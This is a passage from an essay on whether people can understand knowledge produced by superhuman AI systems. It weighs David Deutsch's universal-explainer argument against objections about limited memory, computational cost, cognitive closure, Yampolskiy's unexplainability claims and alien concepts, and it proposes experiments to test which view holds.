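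Thurston described something similar from his own career. In the 1970s he proved a rapid series of theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Other mathematicians began to leave the subject, and some advised students to avoid it because Thurston was solving its open problems. He came to think that people had needed to learn his way of thinking as well as his theorems. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces he put much more effort into explaining the background, and many people joined in. His colleagues had lost interest in foliations even though the theorems were correct and he understood them. An AI company that publishes a proof and moves on to the next problem gives people even less reason to stay.

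A known proof can be a good place to start. People who study the Riemann proof don't have to worry that the approach will fail after years of effort, and they can ask Claude about any step. But they need some reward for the work, and universities and journals have mostly given credit for finding proofs, with much less for explaining them.

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil announced that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI. Mathematicians were still working through it in late November, and it may contain an error. If it is correct, Masullo will be able to answer questions about every part of it, and number theorists will be able to compare what they learn from it with what they learn from 300,000 lines of code.

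## Whether more time and memory would let people understand anything

Specialists needed about seven weeks to understand the main idea of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, and they may need years for the Riemann proof. With enough patience, they will probably understand it. But some of the knowledge in machines could stay beyond human understanding however long people study it. The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, thinks this can't happen.

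### Deutsch's argument

In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch argues that people are universal explainers, meaning that they can understand anything that can be understood at all. He was replying to the astronomer Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality might be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. The argument has four steps:

1. Thinking, including understanding, is a form of computation.
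2. A brain is a universal computer, apart from its limited speed and memory.
3. So a brain with enough speed and memory could have any thought that an AI system can have.
4. People can increase their speed and memory using the same technology that AI systems use.

A universal computer is a machine that can run any program if it has enough time and memory. In *The Deutsch Files II*, an interview with Naval (2024), Deutsch says that aliens might have computers with more speed or memory than ours, but not ones that could compute things ours can't, unless current physics is wrong.

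There is good evidence that people can carry out any computation, at least with paper. *The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) points out that Alan Turing based his universal machine on a person calculating by fixed rules. People also learn to work such machines by hand, and some of the machines have fewer than two dozen rules. So a person with enough paper and time could calculate AlphaZero's next move.

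The fourth step, which Deutsch gives in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, is that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use that technology to speed up their own thinking. He gives a similar answer to the worry that some concepts need special brain tissue. Such tissue could only receive signals, compute something and send signals on, so an artificial device could do the same job for someone born without it. *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019) concludes that "human brains can think anything that AGIs can", where an AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a machine that thinks as people do.

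### Running a program and understanding it

Someone who calculated AlphaZero's move by hand would still not know why it was good, and Deutsch doesn't claim otherwise. In a conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker, which Joseph Walker published as *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch says that a universal machine can be programmed to speak any language, but somebody has to create the knowledge needed to do so. In *The Deutsch Files III* (Naval, 2024), he adds that learning is always a creative act by the learner, so a teacher can't simply transfer an explanation to a student.

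A commenter in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, an online discussion of the book, illustrates the difference with the Ackermann function. It has three rules:

$$A(0,n) = n+1, \qquad A(m,0) = A(m-1,1), \qquad A(m,n) = A(m-1,\,A(m,n-1))$$

With an endless notebook and endless time, the commenter could in principle compute $A(5,5)$ but would have nothing to say about the result. Conversely, anyone who knows the proven formula $A(3,n) = 2^{n+3}-3$ can immediately write down $A(3,100)$ as $2^{103}-3$, while a supercomputer that only followed the three rules would not finish within the age of the universe.

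Deutsch's case for universal computation is much stronger than his case for universal explanation. If thinking is computation, some program would give a suitably enlarged brain any understanding that a machine has. But it doesn't follow that a person could acquire that program by learning, starting from the ideas they have now. Deutsch thinks they can, because people can reach any idea and criticise it, but he offers this as a conjecture. In the book, he guesses that every true AI would also be a general-purpose explainer. He has also said that nobody can prove anything about AGI without a theory of what it is.

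He doesn't think chess engines understand anything, because their programmers have confined them to one goal. In his view, AlphaZero may have no explanation for its queen move, and people would then have to create one themselves.

### Finite memory and borrowed memory

Turing's universal machine has unlimited memory, which no brain has. Another commenter in the discussion argues that a limit on how much a brain can hold in memory therefore also limits what kinds of things it can understand. Suppose someone checking that every opening bracket in a formula has a matching closing bracket can keep track of only four open brackets at once. They will fail on a formula that has five open at once, even if they think faster.

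People who can't keep track of many nested brackets in their heads can easily do it on paper, by making a mark for every opening bracket and crossing one out for every closing bracket. Deutsch told Walker that his own computer also has a finite memory, but behaves exactly like a universal machine until that memory runs out. So limited memory matters only where people can't add the kind they need, as with the five variables in Halford's experiment.

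It is also unclear who understands the result when a person relies heavily on paper. A commenter compares this with Searle's Chinese Room. The best-known reply to Searle is that the man, the rulebook and the room together understand Chinese. Choi objects that defenders of this reply can't say where in the system the understanding is, or how to measure it.

Deutsch quotes a remark by Einstein, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." The same commenter suggests that Einstein wrote things down to avoid forgetting them and to catch errors, then took the important points back into his head and reasoned further with them. So notes can lead to understanding if the important points are few enough to hold in one's head.

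The commenter adds that as a small child he could have learned to carry out the steps of logic without knowing why he was doing them. If he had forgotten a step, he couldn't have worked it out again and might not even have noticed it was missing. A good test of whether adults understand a machine's proof would be to remove a page and see whether they notice and can replace it.

Deutsch's other remedy is to add hardware to the brain. The commenter accepts that someone whose brain was gradually extended might understand anything, but doubts that this person could explain it to their present self. In that case, Deutsch would be right about what people could become, but this would be little help to a number theorist reading the Riemann proof today. Patel also doubts that memory and speed will be easy to expand, and nobody yet knows how to increase a person's working memory from four items to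 forty.

### What a computation costs

A task can be computable and still take far too long. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in a 2013 essay, *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, that philosophers shouldn't dismiss how long a computation takes as a practical detail.

Deutsch's own example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities. With $n$ cities, there are

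$$\frac{(n-1)!}{2}$$

possible trips. That is 181,440 for ten cities and about $7 \times 10^{79}$ for sixty, which is close to the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. Clever methods avoid trying every trip, but nobody knows one that is fast in every case. Deutsch concedes to Patel that many of these problems would take people longer than the age of the universe.

Some computations can't be shortened much, however clever the method. Computer scientists have proved, for example, that some problems with an input of length $n$ can be solved in about $n^3$ steps, but that no program can solve them in $n^2$. If a machine performs $10^{15}$ steps that can't be skipped in one second, a person doing one step a second would need about 32 million years to repeat them.

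Deutsch can reply that understanding doesn't require repeating the computation. He tells Horgan in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch* that explanation is not the same as prediction. On a flat map, for example, the shortest round trip never crosses itself, because replacing two crossing roads with two that don't cross makes the trip shorter. Anyone can understand this without finding the shortest trip. But if they ask why one particular trip is shorter than all the others that don't cross themselves, the only answer may be that a computer has ruled the others out. A faster mind could check more trips but might not find a better reason.

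### Concepts that may be closed to people

The philosopher Colin McGinn doubts that humans can form every concept they would need to understand everything. He argued in 1989 that a mind can be cognitively closed to something, meaning that it can't form the concepts needed to understand it. He thought that people may be closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness, even though that property would be a natural one.

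Deutsch replies that believing in a realm only superhumans could explain is no better than believing in gods. This is unfair to McGinn, since nobody considers quantum theory supernatural even though chimpanzees cannot understand it.

Deutsch's better reply is that understanding may have a threshold. Even a simple machine can run every program once it is universal, and no later machine can reach a higher level. If explaining works the same way, people have crossed the threshold, chimpanzees haven't, and an AI system can't reach a level above ours.

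*The end of radical concept nativism* partly supports the idea that more time and memory would let people understand anything. It notes that a learner with a universal system for combining the concepts it already has can express every possible computation. So any concept that a machine computes should have some definition that people could write down. But the definition might be far too long to use, much as a sentence becomes tedious when "not both" is the only connective allowed.

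A bigger problem for Deutsch's argument is his guess that an ape could have a fully human intellect if someone rewired its neurons to run a human mind's program. If so, the ape's brain is already good enough, and the ape fails to understand quantum theory because it lacks the program and can't learn it. People might be in the same position relative to an AI system. Deutsch would say that no program has greater reach than a human mind's, but he needs to show this. He admits in the book that there could be intermediate levels of universality and only tentatively assumes that there aren't.

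The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a related distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014) between a machine that thinks like a person but faster and one that thinks better. Suppose a proof depends on 30 yes-or-no choices. Trying every combination, at one a second, would take a person up to 34 years. A mind with the judgement to make each choice correctly would need half a minute. The person could then follow the finished proof easily, but without that judgement they would face another long search on the next problem. People may therefore find a better mind's results much easier to learn than its way of finding them.

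Patel tests Deutsch's view against differences between people. He says that 21 to 24 percent of American adults score at the lowest level in a national literacy survey and can't, for example, total a bank deposit slip, and he asks whether they could learn quantum computing. Deutsch says they could, apart from people with brain damage, if they wanted to enough and first learned the culture that quantum computing belongs to. He compares them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work.

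Patel replies that identical twins raised apart have very similar IQ scores, which suggests that the difference is partly in the brain. Deutsch thinks researchers may have missed some other cause, such as how parents respond to a child's appearance. The survey can't settle this, because nobody has given its participants years of good physics teaching. But it is hard to see what evidence would count against Deutsch's view if he can always blame failure on missing knowledge or motivation.

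### Yampolskiy's case for incomprehensible AI

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy reaches almost the opposite conclusion. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he argues that advanced AI systems will make some decisions for which no explanation is both completely accurate and completely comprehensible to any human.

He gives the example of a network that decides on a mortgage from 100 facts about the applicant. A list of every fact and weight would be useless to a person, and an explanation that mentioned only the two most important facts would be inaccurate because the other 98 also contributed.

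Whether the short explanation is inaccurate depends on the question it answers. Suppose an applicant needs 50 points, and the two main facts keep the score at 30 or below whatever the other 98 are. Then the two facts fully explain the refusal, although they don't give the exact score. Yampolskiy's argument is stronger in close cases, where many small contributions decide the result.

He also uses a counting argument. There are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter ones, counting the empty string, so no method can shorten all eight without giving two of them the same short form. The same is true at every length. Some decisions might therefore have no accurate explanation shorter than the model and data behind them. But the argument shows only that incompressible strings exist, and a useful decision need not resemble one. Suzuki and Wang's inequality on faithful explanations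 gives more careful support for a similar conclusion.

Two of Yampolskiy's other arguments don't separate people from machines. According to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, any consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Yampolskiy matches decisions with statements and explanations with proofs, and infers that some decisions have no explanation. But a machine using the same axioms couldn't prove the statements either, and he admits that the matching may not preserve what the decisions are about. He also argues that weak machines can't recognise some patterns that stronger ones can. A simple example is the bracket problem, which a person with paper can solve. He accepts that people would match the stronger machines if they had infinite time, but thinks they will still fail in practice because they hold about seven items in mind and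 a machine might hold a trillion.

His view is therefore closer to Deutsch's than it first appears. They agree that people have too little memory but disagree about whether technology can make up for it. Yampolskiy also says that understanding a concept might require an IQ above 250, which nobody has ever scored. But IQ measures how people compare with one another, so it's unclear what it would mean for a concept to require a particular score.

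He concludes that no non-trivial explanation can be both accurate and understandable. His chess example seems to contradict this. A program could explain a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves, and a strong player could follow every line. He is right about the more modest practical point that a system limited to decisions it could explain would sometimes have to pass up better ones. Kirchner and colleagues found a small loss of performance of this kind when they trained a model to write checkable solutions.

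### Alien concepts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe precisely what would have to be true for people to understand a model's internals. Like Schut and colleagues, they separate a machine's concepts, $C_M$, from people's, $C_H$. Some machine concepts outside $C_H$ may become understandable with effort, translation or a good explanation. The rest are alien concepts, which affect what the model does but which people can't understand:

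$$C_A \subset C_M \setminus C_H$$

Their strong principle of explanatory optimism is that people can understand everything important to how an intelligence behaves, given enough time, good explanations, and tools to extend memory. The weak principle covers only most of the important behaviour. Like Deutsch, they compare explanation with computation, and they hope that some minds can understand any other mind of the same "explanatory complexity class".

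They present both principles as conjectures and say they give no arguments for either. They also leave the complexity class undefined, so a supporter could answer any counterexample by saying the machine belongs to a higher class. They ask other researchers to state the principles formally and then try to prove them.

Even the weak principle might not be enough for people who want to learn from a superhuman model. A chess program might play 95 moves out of 100 for reasons grandmasters already know and win because of the other five. If those five depend on alien concepts, people could understand most of the program's behaviour and still learn nothing new about chess.

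Ayonrinde and Jaburi also describe alien concepts as ones that nobody can effectively translate into human terms, but an untranslatable concept may still be learnable. Nobody could have defined an electron's spin using Aristotle's vocabulary, yet physics students learn it through new mathematics, experiments and many exercises.

### Forty facts at once

Suppose a superhuman model predicts that a large machine will jam, and the reason depends on 40 yes-or-no facts. Anyone can check a single fact, but nobody has enough memory to hold all 40 in mind at once.

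In one version, a shaft passes through 40 gearboxes, some of which reverse its direction, and the machine jams if the shaft ends up turning the wrong way. Someone who knows about only 39 of the gearboxes can't tell whether it will jam. But one person with an ordinary memory who knows about all 40 can work it out by going down the line, because at each gearbox they only have to keep in mind the current direction and whether that gearbox reverses it.

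In another version, the facts describe ten parts, with four facts about each. The four facts can combine in 16 ways, but only whether the part sticks matters to the rest of the machine. Ten people can each study one part and report in one word whether it sticks. Others can combine the ten reports in groups of four, four and two, and one person can then combine the three results. If each group's result is also one word, the whole argument takes 14 small steps, none involving more than four things. An experienced engineer might not need the team, because "this part sticks" has become a single chunk for them.

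This works only because the reports are short. To find out whether a short report is possible, the team could write a table with a row for each of the 16 combinations and a column for every possible state of the other 36 facts. If two rows are identical, the report doesn't need to distinguish those two combinations. If there are only two different rows, one word is enough. If all 16 rows are different, the report has to be as long as the facts it replaces.

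Suppose a coin toss had decided the outcome for each combination of the 40 facts. There are $2^{40}$, or about 1.1 trillion, combinations, and almost certainly no rule shorter than the full table gives all the outcomes. A team could store the table and look up any answer, but nobody could say why the machine jams. Even someone who could hold all 40 facts in mind couldn't explain it, because the outcomes were random.

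A larger memory would help when a real pattern can't be divided. For example, the outcome might depend on a simple relation between ten parts, none of which can be usefully summarised. A person who could hold 40 things in mind might see the relation immediately, while someone who can hold four might only ever check it step by step. If Deutsch is right, adding memory to the second person's brain would let them see it too.

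The team has succeeded if a member can explain why the machine jams, predict what would happen if one fact changed, and handle a similar machine without the model. Having to repeat the whole procedure whenever a fact changes counts as failure, even if the team gets every answer right.

### Not yet understood or not understandable

If even one person learns an idea, then people can understand it, but many failed attempts to learn it don't prove that they can't. For example, modular multiplication in a neural network looked disordered until someone tried the right mathematics. A year earlier, people could easily have mistaken it for an alien concept.

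Someone can show that a large model has a short description by finding one, but may never be able to prove that it has none. Gregory Chaitin, who said that comprehension is compression, proved that any consistent system of axioms has a complexity limit above which it can't prove, for any particular string, that no shorter program produces it.

Experiments could still provide evidence. Researchers could choose a concept that clearly improves a model's decisions, teach it to people for months, and test them regularly on new cases without the model. They could give some groups more time, better notes or a tutor. Deutsch would expect scores to keep rising as people got more help. If the concept is closed to people in McGinn's sense, scores should stay near chance whatever help they get. A rise that soon stopped would be harder to interpret, because people can learn useful signs of a concept without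 grasping it.

To help find the obstacle, researchers could teach a second neural network from the same lessons while limiting it to about four items at a time. If it learned the concept only when they raised the limit to 40, memory would be the likely obstacle for people too, and better tools might remove it. If it learned with the low limit and people still didn't, the obstacle would have to be something other than memory, such as missing background or a concept that human minds don't form. Repeated failures by different learners, using different notations, would then make closure more plausible.

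Nobody could have run such a test before superhuman models existed. One commenter on Deutsch's argument says that if there is something people can't think of, they can only notice that they are confused. When a model plays better because of some pattern in its activations, researchers have something specific to try to teach. AlphaZero's concept vectors are good candidates, but each grandmaster saw only four solutions per concept, far too few to tell whether a concept is impossible for people to understand or just hard.
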